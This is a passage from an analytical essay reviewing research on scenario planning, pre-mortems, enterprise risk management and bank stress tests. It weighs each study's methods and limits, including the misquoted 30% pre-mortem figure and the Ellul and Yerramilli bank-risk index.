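Derbyshire and colleagues write that experiments on scenario planning are extremely rare. They count at least 23 ways of creating scenarios, few of which anyone has tested. Some researchers think experiments are the wrong tool, because scenario planning is a long social process within a particular company and a laboratory removes most of what might make it work. Derbyshire and colleagues agree that no single step can be expected to produce the whole effect, but reply that doctors test drugs separately even when patients will also need other help. They want researchers to use case studies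 to suggest explanations of how scenarios work, and experiments to test those explanations.

Parolin, McAloone and Pigosso (2023), in *The Effects of Scenarios on Decision-Making Quality in Early Design*, tested 11 employees of a manufacturer and 36 engineering students. Everyone had ten minutes to choose between two product designs, one of which might be cheaper and the other better for the environment, and then answered questions about how they had decided. They then repeated the task with two new designs, and this time 28 received scenarios while the other 19 did not.

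The researchers report that scenarios had a positive effect on six of seven aspects of good decision-making, but none of the differences was statistically significant. On three of the six, the scenario group's scores stayed level or fell slightly, and the effect was positive only because the control group's scores fell further. For instance, the control group's average score for considering uncertainty dropped by 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 4, although the group had only repeated the same task. With 47 people, the experiment was too small to show whether scenarios have a modest effect or none.

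*Overcoming strategic persistence* (Healey and Hodgkinson, 2024) observed what people chose instead of asking for their opinions. Players ran a company in a multi-round business simulation, and to succeed they had to abandon a strategy that had worked before. Those who imagined different futures for the industry were more likely to believe in a new strategy, and therefore more likely to switch to the winning one. The exercise helped less if a player had done very well with the old strategy.

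This is probably the best evidence that scenarios can change decisions, as opposed to opinions. But the game always rewarded switching, so an exercise that just made people restless would have done well in it. The same exercise would do harm in a business whose old strategy was still right. A version of the game that rewarded keeping the original strategy would show whether scenarios improve judgment or only encourage change. The weaker effect on successful players is also discouraging for companies, because the executives who most need to reconsider a strategy are often those who have succeeded with it.

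### From advice to investment

The freight experts were not accountable for their advice, so none of them would lose a budget or a job if a port terminal stood empty in 2040. Phadnis and colleagues acknowledge this, though they saw no sign that the experts took the exercise lightly. They also note that each expert used the scenarios only once, whereas a company like Shell keeps using its scenarios for years, and that nobody knows how long the effect of a single workshop lasts.

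An agency's decision depends on much more than expert opinion. A state transportation department that hears in a workshop that a rail line would be wasteful in two of four scenarios still has to deal with the legislators who promised it, the federal money set aside for it and the contractors already at work. Fifteen percentage points less support for inflexible projects on an anonymous questionnaire might lead to a different spending plan, or might have no effect once officials negotiate the budget.

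Phadnis and colleagues do not report that any of the three agencies built, cancelled or postponed anything because of a workshop. The project's final report, by Caplice and Phadnis (2013), has a chapter on how to fit scenario planning into the established transport planning process. In July 2014, planners from Washington State and the Delaware Valley spoke about using scenarios for freight at a webinar whose slides carry the name of the Federal Transit Administration (2014). So at least some planners were interested, but this does not show that the workshops changed any investment.

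Specialists nevertheless cite the workshops for more than they showed. In their 2026 overview, Chermack and colleagues, including Phadnis and Schoemaker, cite them as evidence that scenario planning helps "leaders develop more flexible strategies". The participants in the third workshop were outside advisers and officials filling in a questionnaire, and the strategies were options the researchers had written for them. A more direct test would compare an agency's spending plans before and after a workshop with those of a similar agency that did not hold one.

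## Experiments on pre-mortems

Pre-mortems should be far easier to test than scenario planning, since they need only a plan, a few people and an hour or two. Yet *Team Performance and Reducing Risk* (Dickinson, 2018) reviewed the research that followed Gary Klein's 2007 article on the method and found that five studies made up most of it, even though a Google search for the technique in March 2018 returned 278,000 results.

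### How a pre-mortem works

The basic steps come from Klein's article. People assume the plan has failed, write down reasons alone and then read them out in turn, starting with the project manager. His 2003 book has an earlier version with more practical detail, which the National Weather Service's *The Pre-Mortem* adapts for American forecasters. In that version, the team has to know the plan beforehand, and the meeting takes about an hour. The leader pretends to look into a crystal ball that shows a complete and embarrassing failure but not its cause.

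In an ordinary critique, the leader asks what might go wrong, and Klein thinks that people with doubts often keep quiet for fear of being impolitic. In a pre-mortem, the leader declares that the project has failed, so finding fault with it is the task. Klein demonstrated the problem with ordinary critiques at a masterclass in 2022, when he gave the audience time to read the workshop's agenda and then asked for comments. Nobody spoke, according to McDermott (2023), who had noticed some oddities in the order of events but didn't mention them.

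Klein's best example comes from a project to give military planners advanced software for air campaigns. One team member, who had said nothing during a lengthy kickoff meeting, pointed out in the pre-mortem that one of the algorithms wouldn't easily fit on some of the laptops used in the field. The software would take hours to run when planners needed quick results, and he thought the project was impractical unless the team found a way round this. The algorithm's developers had already written a powerful shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it. The team switched to the shortcut, and Klein reports that the project was highly successful.

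In this story, people on the team already knew about the problem and the solution, and the meeting got them to mention both. Someone would surely have noticed the slow laptops eventually, perhaps in the first field trial, so the pre-mortem probably helped by revealing the problem earlier, when it was easier to fix. However, the account is Klein's own, and he chose it to illustrate his method.

### The 30% figure

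Klein's article cites only one study, by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington (1989). He writes that imagining an event has already happened "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%". Collins points out in *The premortem* that this is wrong. The 1989 experiment showed that people gave about 30% more reasons when they imagined that an event had certainly happened than when they considered that it might. The researchers did not assess whether the reasons were any good.

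Other publications have repeated the mistake. EFCOG's *Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification*, a guide for contractors at American nuclear sites, says pre-mortems can improve the ability to identify risks by up to 30%. *Multi-method approaches to develop and refine a tobacco cessation workflow*, a paper on helping clinic patients stop smoking, presents the figure as a 30% gain in the accuracy of identifying future outcomes.

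### Confidence in a plan

Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) ran the first experiment on whether pre-mortems reduce overconfidence. They asked 178 university students to assess a plan for dealing with an H1N1 flu outbreak. Some students did a pre-mortem, while others listed pros and cons, listed only cons, wrote a critique, or were in a control group. Collins reports that the pre-mortem lowered confidence in the plan about twice as much as either kind of list. When the students then suggested solutions, confidence rose most in the pre-mortem group.

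A smaller experiment had a similar result. Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, in *Premortem*, asked 53 students about a university's plan to respond to a security breach by giving everyone five days to change their email password. Students who imagined that the plan had failed lost more confidence in it than those who imagined success or did an unrelated task.

Pre-mortems probably do lower confidence, but that is an improvement only if people were too confident to begin with. Nobody in these experiments carried out the plan, so we don't know how much confidence it deserved. If the flu plan was a good one, the students who became less sure of it were wrong to do so.

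A pre-mortem can also lower a team's confidence without changing its plan. Suppose a software team is 90% sure that it can launch in May. After a pre-mortem it is 70% sure, but it launches in May anyway with the same product and budget. Another team might drop from 90% to 70%, hire two more testers, and go back to 90%. A survey at the end would show no change in the second team's confidence, even though only that team changed its plan. The recovery in confidence among the flu-plan students could therefore be a good sign, provided their solutions were sound.

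### Better plans

The experiment most relevant to companies measured the plans themselves. In *How to catch a black swan*, Gallop, Willy and Bischoff (2016) randomly assigned 101 experienced programme managers and engineers from government and the defence industry to teams of four to six. About half learned the pre-mortem and the rest learned brainstorming. Every team then had 45 minutes to identify risks in the same plan and recommend changes. The plan was to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had previously exploded only on contact.

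A panel of senior academics scored the results without knowing which method each team had used. A risk counted as "quality" if it scored above 70 for both creativity and plausibility. Changes to the plan needed similar scores for creativity and usefulness. The pre-mortem teams did better on both risks and changes. They were also better at spotting "black swans", which here meant potentially catastrophic risks that planners had missed in the real project on which the exercise was based.

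The black swans are the study's best feature, because they let the researchers compare the teams' lists with what had gone unnoticed. But each team had four to six people, so there were at most 25 teams, and the experiment in effect compared two groups of about ten teams each. In a dissertation on the same research, Gallop writes that the pre-mortem was superior in "three of the hypothesis tests", which suggests that it was not superior in all of them.

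It is also unclear which part of the pre-mortem helped. Keysor and colleagues cite earlier research in which people produced fewer unique ideas when brainstorming in a group than when working alone. If Gallop's pre-mortem teams followed Klein's steps, they wrote their lists alone before anyone spoke. Brainstorming teams might have done just as well if they had first written in silence for five minutes, without imagining any failure. The same doubt applies to an experiment with 111 auditors from a large accounting firm, described in *Impact of the Type of Audit Team Discussions on Auditors' Generation of Material Frauds* (Trotman, Simnett and Khalifa, 2009). Dickinson reports that the pre-mortem led to more and better ideas about possible fraud than brainstorming did.

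Only one experiment had people carry out their plans. In *Premortem light* (2016), 48 officer cadets at Michigan Technological University worked in small teams on six unfamiliar field challenges. Each team used a short pre-mortem for three of them and its usual way of checking plans for the other three. With the pre-mortem, the teams made better plans and fewer errors, were less likely to fixate on one approach, and took no longer overall. A fuller analysis with 52 cadets produced similar results.

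Because each team used both methods, differences in ability between teams can't explain the result. This is good evidence that a pre-mortem can improve what people do as well as what they write down. But the cadets were planning tasks they would start within minutes and had no reason to defend their plans, while a company's managers may have spent a year arguing for a plan before anyone asks them to imagine it failing.

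Asking people directly for the worst case may work nearly as well as a pre-mortem. In a laboratory study at the same university, 72 people used one of the two methods to check their group's plan for an engineering task, and the number of reasons and solutions did not differ significantly. In another, 82 people checked a complex, unfamiliar plan, and the pre-mortem produced more reasons than asking for the worst case.

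### A large study that found no change in action

The largest study of pre-mortems is much less encouraging. *Problems with Premortems*, a 2021 poster by Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, describes three preregistered studies and a pilot, with 2,345 people in total, all recruited online. In the main studies, 937 people predicted basketball playoffs, 708 made fantasy football predictions and 615 set a health goal. In the pilot, 85 people tried to solve anagrams. Everyone except those with health goals could earn money for doing well.

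Participants first made a prediction or set a goal. Some then imagined that it had turned out badly and listed at least two reasons why. Depending on the study, others imagined a good outcome or one not specified as good or bad, or skipped the exercise. Participants also had a chance to improve their results, for instance by doing research or changing their prediction.

The pre-mortem again lowered confidence, especially compared with imagining success, but people who did one were no more likely to take action. They also gave more reasons outside their control, such as bad luck or the weather, which the researchers regard as a self-serving bias. Gandhi and colleagues published a version of the work in the *Academy of Management Proceedings* in 2022.

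The finding about blame is weaker than it looks. A fan who predicts a basketball result has no control over it, so "their best player got injured" is a sensible explanation, not an excuse. People also tend to credit success to their own efforts, so some of the gap may come from the group that imagined success. Outside causes can also be worth knowing about. In one of Klein's examples, an executive suggested that a billion-dollar environmental project had "failed" because interest faded after the chief executive retired. The team couldn't prevent the retirement, but it could have found a second sponsor on the board.

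The finding about action is harder to dismiss. Fans may have had little useful research to do, but the 615 participants with a health goal could usually act on it. If imagining failure strongly motivated people to act, the effect should have shown up in that group.

### Whether the results conflict

Gandhi and colleagues studied individuals, while Gallop and colleagues studied teams. Klein's laptop story suggests that this difference could matter a lot, because a person working alone can't learn of concerns that a colleague has kept quiet about. Keysor and colleagues had 43 students do a pre-mortem either alone or in a group, and found no significant difference in how far their confidence fell. The sample was small, though, and the plan was again the one about email passwords, about which each student probably knew little that the others didn't.

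A more important difference, I would argue, is hidden in the instructions.

Gallop's teams had to submit a list of changes to the plan, and the panel judged the quality of those changes, whereas Gandhi's participants were free to change nothing. Both results could therefore be right, because a pre-mortem may help people revise a plan better when they are told to revise it, yet do little to make them revise it without being told.

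To test whether pre-mortems change decisions, researchers could give each team its own plan, have half the teams do a pre-mortem, and then let every team decide whether to change its plan. Such experiments are rare for any method of improving judgment. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias to Improve Organizational Decisions* (Fasolo, Heard and Scopelliti, 2024) reviewed 100 experiments on reducing bias and found only two on group decisions.

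### Pre-mortems on real projects

*Premortems in Game Development Teams* (Roose, Lehman and Veinott, 2023) comes closest to that test, though it had no comparison group. It followed ten teams (68 people) that held pre-mortems on their own projects, early in a year-long effort to make a video game. On average, each team listed 17.8 reasons for failure and 16.7 ways to deal with them. A common worry was that the game was too complex, with too many levels or branching storylines. Most teams identified solutions, but few scaled back their designs.

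This may be because some solutions required bigger sacrifices than others. A team worried about poor communication can add a weekly meeting, but cutting half the levels to reduce complexity means giving up much of the game it wanted to make. Most teams kept the complexity even though they had identified the risk and written down a remedy.

Dickinson describes a more encouraging classroom study by Luth, Flinchbaugh and Crawford (2017), with 187 undergraduates in six classes. After a pre-mortem, student teams became better at seeing one another's perspectives and took steps to improve their results.

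The longest record from a workplace comes from the Savannah River Site, a nuclear complex in South Carolina, where contractors began using pre-mortems soon after Klein's article appeared. They added a step in which the whole team works out how to handle each risk, and they invite "wild card" members from outside the project to challenge its assumptions. EFCOG, a group of contractors at US Department of Energy sites, reviewed 39 of these sessions, which took about three hours each. Teams identified 1,232 risks, an average of 32 per session. Of the 425 risks that entered project risk registers, 313 (74%) came from pre-mortems, and the rest came from later reviews of each part of the project.

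EFCOG concluded that pre-mortems find risks far more efficiently than other techniques. But the pre-mortem always came first, before the obvious risks had been listed, and a different method used first might have found most of them too. The later reviews found major, moderate and minor risks in roughly the same proportions as the pre-mortems. EFCOG also counted only risks, so its figures can't show how often a project changed its design, budget or schedule because of a pre-mortem.

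### Pre-mortems after the decision

Some advocates don't expect a pre-mortem to stop a project. Koller and Lovallo, a McKinsey partner and a professor of business strategy, say companies should hold one after deciding to go ahead, and that it is "not designed to change the decision about whether to do the project". They think this makes people more willing to be candid, since nobody's project is at stake. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, quoted in Adam Smith, Esq.'s *The Premortem* (2017), praised the method but guessed that it would generally lead companies to adjust a plan rather than abandon it.

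A company that holds a pre-mortem after approving a project can't fairly cite it as evidence that it considered stopping. If a drug maker approves a new factory in March and holds the pre-mortem in April, the meeting might lead it to order a backup generator, but it has already decided to build the factory.

Investors usually have to decide only whether to go ahead, and Klein came to think that many of them were using his method badly. He wrote a 2019 manuscript, *Rendering a Powerful Tool Flaccid: The Misuse of Premortems on Wall Street*, with Paul Sonkin and Paul Johnson, both former investors and finance professors. The three discussed the manuscript, the method's limits, and alternatives such as appointing a devil's advocate in *Conducting Pre-Mortem Analysis*, an episode of the investment podcast Capital Allocators.

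Some misuses of the pre-mortem are easy to recognise by comparing them with Klein's original steps. For example, a fund might require the analyst who recommends a share to add a paragraph headed "pre-mortem" on what might go wrong. Nobody has declared the investment a failure, nobody else has written anything, and the only person looking for faults is the one who wants the fund to buy the share. Koller and Lovallo warn against a milder version of this problem when they say that neither the chief executive nor the project's champion should run the session.

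## Enterprise risk management in firms and banks

Enterprise risk management tries to cover everything a company does, whereas a pre-mortem deals with one plan. The argument for it is that a danger can look small in every department and still be large for the company. Ben Bernanke, chairman of the Federal Reserve during the 2008 financial crisis, gave the example of firms whose senior managers knew about the subprime mortgages on their books but did not realise that they were also exposed to them through off-balance-sheet vehicles, trading partners and complex securities.

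A company-wide list might have shown those managers the total, but most research on ERM does not directly address whether they would then have sold anything. The largest studies compare the share prices, profits or losses of companies with stronger and weaker programmes. A few researchers have spent years inside companies finding out who uses the risk reports.

### The value of insurers with ERM

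In *Evidence of the Value of Enterprise Risk Management* (2015), Hoyt and Liebenberg summarise their 2011 study of 117 publicly traded American insurers, 23 of which adopted ERM between 1998 and 2005. Insurers did not have to report whether they used ERM. The researchers therefore searched for phrases such as "chief risk officer" and "holistic risk management", checked each result, and dated adoption from the earliest evidence, according to Merriman's synopsis in *The Value of Enterprise Risk Management*.

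They measured each insurer's value with Tobin's Q, which here is the market value of its shares plus its liabilities, divided by the assets in its accounts. A Q of 1.10 means that investors value the company at 10% more than those assets. The average Q was 1.128 for insurers with ERM and 1.085 for those without it, a gap of about 4%. After statistical adjustment, the gap grew to about 20%.

The adjustment was necessary because the adopters differed from other insurers to begin with. For example, they were larger, and big institutional investors owned more of their shares. Hoyt and Liebenberg estimated two equations together, one predicting which insurers would adopt ERM and the other predicting Q, to account for hidden traits that affect both adoption and value.

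If ERM added 0.199 to Q, as the model estimates, the adopters would have averaged about 0.93 without it, lower than at least three quarters of the Q values in the whole sample. That is a large effect to attribute to programmes that had been running for less than three years on average during the study. The model also assumes that some traits, such as institutional ownership, affect adoption but don't directly affect value. If large investors prefer valuable insurers, the 20% estimate is unreliable.

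Another problem is that the search could detect only what became public about each company. Rating agencies were starting to reward ERM at the time, and Standard & Poor's made risk management a separate category of its analysis in 2005. Investors might therefore have paid more for an insurer that announced a programme even if its managers ignored it, as Meyer and Rowan's argument would suggest.

Later results are mixed. *The Valuation Implications of Enterprise Risk Management Maturity*, which uses scores from 2006 to 2011, links mature programmes to 25% higher firm value and finds that top executives' involvement is among the aspects that matter most. But *The Effects of Risk Management Programs on Financial Professionals' Judgments* (Boyle, 2015) cites a study of American insurers by McShane and colleagues (2011), which used rating agencies' assessments of ERM and found no relationship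 between ERM and value. McShane and colleagues wondered whether a strong programme might hold back a company's growth.

The best evidence in Hoyt and Liebenberg's article that ERM changed a decision is a single example. In late 2002 the insurer ACE hired Donald Watson, a former Standard & Poor's director, to run its ERM programme. Watson said in 2004 that the programme had raised awareness of $15 billion that ACE was due to recover from reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers. In response, ACE started to look for reinsurers with better credit and to keep more of the risk itself. But this account comes from Watson himself, and ACE's finance department might well have worried about the $15 billion without him.

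### Banks before and during the 2008 crisis

Hoyt and Liebenberg could tell whether an insurer had ERM, but not how much power its risk staff had. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2012) tried to measure that power at 72 listed American banking groups, which held 78% of the banking system's assets at the end of 2007.

Their index has six parts, taken mostly from public filings. Four concern the chief risk officer, who oversees risk across the whole bank: whether the bank has one, whether the officer ranks as an executive, whether the officer is among the bank's five best-paid people, and how the officer's pay compares with the chief executive's. The other two are whether at least one independent director on the board's risk committee has experience in banking or finance, and whether that committee meets more often than the average bank's. The researchers combined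 the six parts into one score using principal component analysis, a statistical technique that sets the weights from the data.

In 1994, 40% of the banks had a chief risk officer. By 2008 all of them did, so having one no longer distinguished careful banks from careless ones. The officer's standing still varied a lot. In 2009, fewer than half of the banks had a risk officer among their five best-paid executives.

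Ellul and Yerramilli took each bank's average score for 2005 and 2006 and compared it with the bank's results in 2007 and 2008. Banks with higher scores had fewer bad loans, higher profits and better returns for shareholders. They also had lower "tail risk", the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. A bank with a score one standard deviation higher had about 10.6% less tail risk.

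The relationship also held from 1995 to 2010, when the average tail risk was 4.7%. A rise of one standard deviation in the index went with a 5.4% to 13.2% reduction in tail risk, depending on the method. For a bank whose shares usually fell by 4.7% on its worst days, that would mean falls of about 4.1% to 4.4% instead, which is a useful improvement but would not save a bank from collapse.

A cautious bank might make safe loans and also pay its risk officer well, even if the officer has no effect on the loans. Ellul and Yerramilli looked for signs of this in banks' behavior after the 1998 Russian financial crisis. If banks adjusted their controls to their risks, those with the largest losses should have strengthened their risk functions most. They did not, and their risk functions remained weaker than other banks' for years. This suggests that each bank has a fairly fixed attitude to risk,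 which could explain both its controls and its losses.

The researchers dealt with this partly by comparing each bank with itself over time, which removes the effect of any attitude to risk that stays the same. Banks still had lower tail risk after years in which their index was higher. But a bank's attitude can change. For example, a new chief executive might cut risky lending and promote the risk officer at the same time.

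To allow for that, the researchers predicted each bank's later score from the average change among other banks of similar size between 1998 and 2000, when many banks strengthened their risk functions. A single bank's change of attitude should have little effect on what its peers did. Higher predicted scores were also linked to lower tail risk.

This method is weakened by the possibility that banks of similar size were alike in ways other than their risk officers. For example, a 1999 law that removed some restrictions on what banks could do may have changed their business as well as their controls. Ellul and Yerramilli say only that changing attitudes to risk cannot explain the whole relationship. They believe both that strong risk functions restrain bankers and that cautious banks choose strong risk functions, and they think the two effects are very difficult to separate.

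The study's closest measure of a decision is each bank's holdings of risky mortgage securities, since share prices and bad loans are outcomes. In a May 2010 draft, Ellul and Yerramilli reported that banks with strong risk functions held fewer of these securities. In the 2012 version, this result was no longer statistically significant once they controlled more fully for bank size. The scores were not significantly related to derivatives trading either.

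Banks with stronger risk functions did better in the crisis, but it is not clear what they did differently. The difference seems more likely to lie in their loans than in their securities. Ellul and Yerramilli cite Keys and colleagues (2009), who found that borrowers defaulted less often on mortgages from lenders with relatively well-paid risk managers.

Board committees may also deserve some of the credit given to risk officers. When Ellul and Yerramilli split the index into its components, lower tail risk and fewer bad loans during the crisis were associated mainly with the quality of the board committee, while higher profits were associated with the risk officer's relative pay.

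### Three Italian companies over seven years

*The organizational dynamics of Enterprise Risk Management* (Arena, Arnaboldi and Azzone, 2010) followed three companies in Italy from 2002 to 2008. All three, which the paper gives the pseudonyms Phoedrus, Cicero and Virgilio, claimed to have ERM. The researchers interviewed 23 managers, most of them more than once, and read internal documents.

Phoedrus, a gas company, carried out its ERM exercise only once, in 2003, because its parent company required a risk map. The internal auditor sent managers a 26-item questionnaire and had trouble getting answers. He used the results to adjust his own audit plan, and nobody updated the map. When researchers later asked managers about the exercise, they barely remembered it. Nobody at Phoedrus had to respond to the map, whereas a bank that fails a regulator's stress test must respond to the result.

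Phoedrus already had a unit, separate from ERM, that assessed dangers to workers and the environment, and site managers used its list to plan spending on repairs and equipment. ERM added little to this assessment. If Arena and colleagues had studied only the ERM programme, they might have concluded that risk assessment had no influence at Phoedrus.

**Cicero**, a telecommunications company, introduced ERM in 2005 to comply with a code for listed companies. It hired a former auditing consultant as chief risk officer. He held workshops with managers in the first year, but after that he sent them only an annual questionnaire and a report. The head of the unit responsible for budgeting asked the researchers, "What is ERM? Should I know it?" After they explained, he remembered it as something internal audit did for the board.

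Cicero also had specialists whom managers trusted, in its security department. They put about 130 detailed questions on computer and network risks to the business units, then negotiated a budget with top executives. The head of that department was the only manager interviewed who valued the risk officer's work. He used it to keep up with regulations, though the programme's designers probably had a different user in mind.

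Virgilio, an automation and information technology company, began its enterprise risk management programme in 1999 and 2000 on its parent company's orders. In 2003, after an investigation into alleged illegal payments, it reorganised and had the chief risk officer report to the controller, who ran the budget. Managers had to estimate how much each risk could reduce operating profit, and to include in their budgets any risk that was more likely than not to occur and would cost more than a set amount. The company also used these estimates of profit at risk to help set bonuses.

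The controller compared the budgets with the company's risk map. If a business unit had overlooked something big, such as the possible failure of a large project, headquarters could set money aside without telling the unit. These reserves are the study's clearest example of decisions that came from ERM, because the controller used the map to find what the units had missed. One manager also said that having to budget for risks had made the managers realise that some of their targets were in danger.

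Virgilio differed from the other two companies in several ways. Its parent had presented ERM as a way to create value, not just to comply with rules. Virgilio estimated risks in money, whereas the other two used rating scales, and its local risk managers discussed the figures with each business unit. The recent scandal had also made its managers less sure that they already understood their risks. Managers at Phoedrus and Cicero felt that existing specialists already handled the important risks, which left the person running ERM with little to offer.

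With only one success, we can't tell which of these differences mattered most. A company that copied Virgilio's bonus rules without having had a scandal might end up with another questionnaire that people ignore. Arena and colleagues do not claim that Virgilio predicted its risks better than the others.

### Risk officers and strategic decisions

Anette Mikes's research on banks gives reasons to doubt that ERM can be made to matter just by putting it in the budget, as Virgilio might suggest. In a discussion paper, Mikes described two forms of ERM. In the form she called "value-based", risk figures were part of formal planning and performance measurement, but risk management stayed neutral when executives discussed strategic choices. In the "strategic" form, risk staff had little to do with formal planning, but senior risk officers could put issues on the agenda and influence executives' discussions.

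The difference matters when a bank considers an unusual decision, such as buying a rival. Its risk staff might supply a figure for every line of the annual budget but have no say in the purchase. At another bank, the risk officer might persuade the chief executive not to buy, despite having no role in the budget. A researcher who looked only at planning documents would probably conclude, wrongly, that ERM had influence at the first bank and not the second.

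*From counting risk to making risk count* (Mikes, 2011), a later study based on two detailed case studies and 53 interviews at five other large banks, links these roles to attitudes towards numbers. Some risk departments were enthusiastic about measurement and kept extending it. Others were sceptical and focused on giving top management alternative scenarios and expert opinions about emerging risks. *Risk Management at Crunch Time* adds that the sceptics used models, but for a narrower set of risks, and relied on veteran experts for many decisions.

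Risk officers were gaining access to executives before the financial crisis. *Chief Risk Officers at Crunch Time*, which covers 15 international banks between June 2006 and June 2007, reports that more than half of their chief risk officers were frequently involved in firm-wide strategic decisions. This figure measures attendance more than influence. A better measure of influence would be how often a bank dropped or changed a deal after its risk officer objected.

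### An experiment with a serious and a token programme

Boyle, DeZoort and Hermanson (2018), in *Risk Management Programs' Effect on Financial Professionals' Accountability and Investment Decisions*, tested whether the seriousness of a risk management programme affects the people who work under it. They asked experienced financial professionals to imagine working for a household appliance maker that was considering a new "swift-cook" oven.

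The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of two descriptions of the company's ERM programme. In the robust version, the board and top executives supported the programme, and an experienced chief risk officer met them regularly and got results. In the ceremonial version, the programme existed to show compliance, and a controller with no special training in risk made sure that "risk oversight" appeared in the board minutes once a year. Some participants read that the oven needed a large investment and others a small one.

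Participants then rated how likely they were to recommend the oven, from 0 to 100. The average was 40.6 with the robust programme and 39.6 with the ceremonial one, a difference that chance could easily explain. The type of programme also made no significant difference to how much time they would spend on the recommendation or how widely they would consult. The robust programme did make them feel more accountable to top management, with an average rating of 85, compared with about 78 for the ceremonial one.

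Boyle and colleagues present this as good news, because a robust programme did not seem to make people too timid to invest. But in his dissertation on the same experiment, Boyle had predicted that it would make them more cautious and make them try harder. The results could equally mean that a robust programme makes people feel more accountable without changing what they recommend.

The experiment was too small to rule out that a robust programme makes people moderately more or less willing to invest. Of the 88 people who finished it, the researchers excluded 28 who gave wrong answers to questions about the descriptions, which left 60. Willingness to invest varied so much among those 60 that the margin of error on the one-point difference is about 11 points in either direction.

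A written case also leaves out most of what an ERM programme does. A real risk officer might discover that the oven's only supplier of heating elements was close to bankruptcy, and the company might delay the launch because of that information or because the officer had the authority to insist. In the experiment, both groups had the same facts about the oven, and nobody could object to their recommendation. The null result is therefore weak evidence against the idea that a serious programme makes managers more cautious simply by existing, and almost no evidence about programmes that find new risks or give someone the power to act on them.

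### How managers use the system

The meetings stopped after a year at Cicero but continued at Virgilio. In *The role of interactive style of use in improving risk management effectiveness*, Marc, Arena and Peljhan (2023) looked for the same difference in a survey of 93 medium and large companies in Slovenia. In what they call interactive use, top managers regularly discuss risks with subordinates and question the assumptions behind the reports. In diagnostic use, top managers pay attention only when an indicator goes outside its limits.

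The researchers scored how developed each company's system was, based on features such as a written risk policy, workshops and a risk map. Companies with more developed systems reported more effective risk management, with a standardised effect of 0.231. After the researchers accounted for interactive use, the direct effect fell to 0.083 and was no longer significant. The remaining 0.148 went through interactive use. Companies with more developed systems seemed to benefit mainly because their managers talked about risk more.

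Marc and colleagues slightly overstate their finding when they conclude that interactive use explains the entire effect. About a third of the estimated effect remained direct, and a sample of 93 companies is too small to show that this remainder is zero. The measure of effectiveness is also weak, since it was a single question about whether risk management had helped the company cope with the global financial crisis. At large companies, the person answering was usually responsible for risk management, and someone who enjoys good discussions with top managers may naturally believe that the work is effective.

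The Institute of Internal Auditors' *Enhanced Enterprise Risk Management and Strategic Decision-Making* (2025) summarises a more recent survey of ordinary practice, which covered 567 professionals in January and February 2025. Only 49% said that awareness of risk truly ran through their organisation. Nearly 60% still relied on word-processing files and spreadsheets for ERM, and 21% had a dedicated software platform. The reliance on files and spreadsheets is less worrying than the limited awareness of risk, since a spreadsheet that managers argue over every month could be more useful than an expensive platform they never open.

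### Power's critique and the defence of ERM

Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, argues that ERM can turn into the production of evidence for auditors, which would explain programmes like the one at Phoedrus. According to Arena and colleagues, new codes and laws followed a series of corporate scandals, from Barings Bank to Enron, and tied risk management to internal control, the checks a company uses to show that it is following its rules. The best-known ERM framework, published in 2004 by an American body called COSO, sets out eight elements that a programme should have. Power thinks this framework has great authority even though it oversimplifies organisations and ignores how they actually work.

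An auditor can check that a company has a risk register, that every risk has an owner and that the board discussed the register in March. It is much harder to check whether the register changed how a manager thought about a factory. If the people running ERM know that the auditor will look at the register, they may spend their time on it. They can do this conscientiously and still contribute to decoupling.

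Some of the evidence fits Power's account well. In a 2004 PricewaterhouseCoopers survey cited by Arena and colleagues, chief executives said they saw ERM as a way to satisfy outsiders, with no effect on managers' decisions. Phoedrus and Cicero both assigned ERM to their internal auditors. At Phoedrus, the only sign of ERM that outsiders could see was a statement in the internal control reports that the company had carried out the analysis.

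Virgilio is a counterexample. Its parent also had legal requirements to meet and told its subsidiaries that their outside auditors would review the system every year, but the programme still entered the budget and affected bonuses. A company that has to satisfy auditors can evidently still use ERM, provided that someone with power over money also wants the results.

Defenders of ERM say it catches things that separate departments miss. Hoyt and Liebenberg point out that one division's risk may cancel out another's. If an exporter loses money when the dollar falls and its sister company gains, each could pay for protection that the group does not need, and only someone looking at both would notice. Mikes's work also partly answers Power, who had warned about the spread of risk measurement in banking. She found that some risk departments deliberately limited measurement in favour of scenarios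 and judgment.

Ellul and Yerramilli's bank study provides the strongest statistical defence. It found that a bank's score on the index predicted its losses. The score should not have done so if every bank appointed risk managers merely to satisfy supervisors and gave them no real authority, a possibility the study considered. Power could accept this result and keep his view of paperwork, because the score depends on the risk officer's rank and pay and on having an active, experienced board committee, and not on how well the bank keeps its risk register.

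## Bank stress tests, where a bad result has consequences

Every year the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, estimates how a severe recession would affect the country's largest banks. The result normally helps determine how much capital each bank must hold, and a bank that falls short has to limit what it pays its shareholders. A bank therefore can't disregard a stress test the way Shell's managers could ignore Wack's scenarios or managers at Phoedrus could forget their risk map. This makes the tests good evidence of what happens when a scenario exercise has consequences, including effects its designers did not want.

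Capital here means, roughly, the shareholders' money in the bank, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Regulators compare it with the bank's risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier assets count for more. Most company loans count in full, most mortgages at half their value and US Treasury securities at zero (Levy Economics Institute, *Smoothing the Stress Test*, 2026). A bank with $48 billion of common equity and $400 billion of risk-weighted assets has a capital ratio of 12%.

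### From the scenario to the dividend

The Fed starts by writing a scenario. In the 2026 version, unemployment rises to 10%, house prices fall by 30%, commercial property prices by 39% and share prices by 58%. Banks supply data on their loans, securities and income, and the Fed uses its own models to project each bank's losses and revenue over the next nine quarters. Banks with large trading businesses also face a sudden market shock and the default of a big trading partner. The Federal Reserve (2026) projected that the 32 banks in the test would lose nearly $708 billion, but their revenue would offset some of this, so their combined capital ratio would fall only from 12.8% to 11.2%.

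The Fed uses each bank's lowest projected ratio to calculate a stress capital buffer, which the bank must hold on top of the ordinary minimum of 4.5%. Suppose a bank's ratio starts at 12% and falls to 9%. The bank plans to pay $2 billion in dividends over four quarters, and has $400 billion of risk-weighted assets in the quarter when its ratio is lowest.

Buffer = (12% − 9%) + ($2 billion ÷ $400 billion) = 3% + 0.5% = 3.5%

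The buffer has a floor of 2.5%, which this bank already exceeds. If its ratio had fallen only to 11%, the sum would have been 1.5%, but the buffer would still have been 2.5%.

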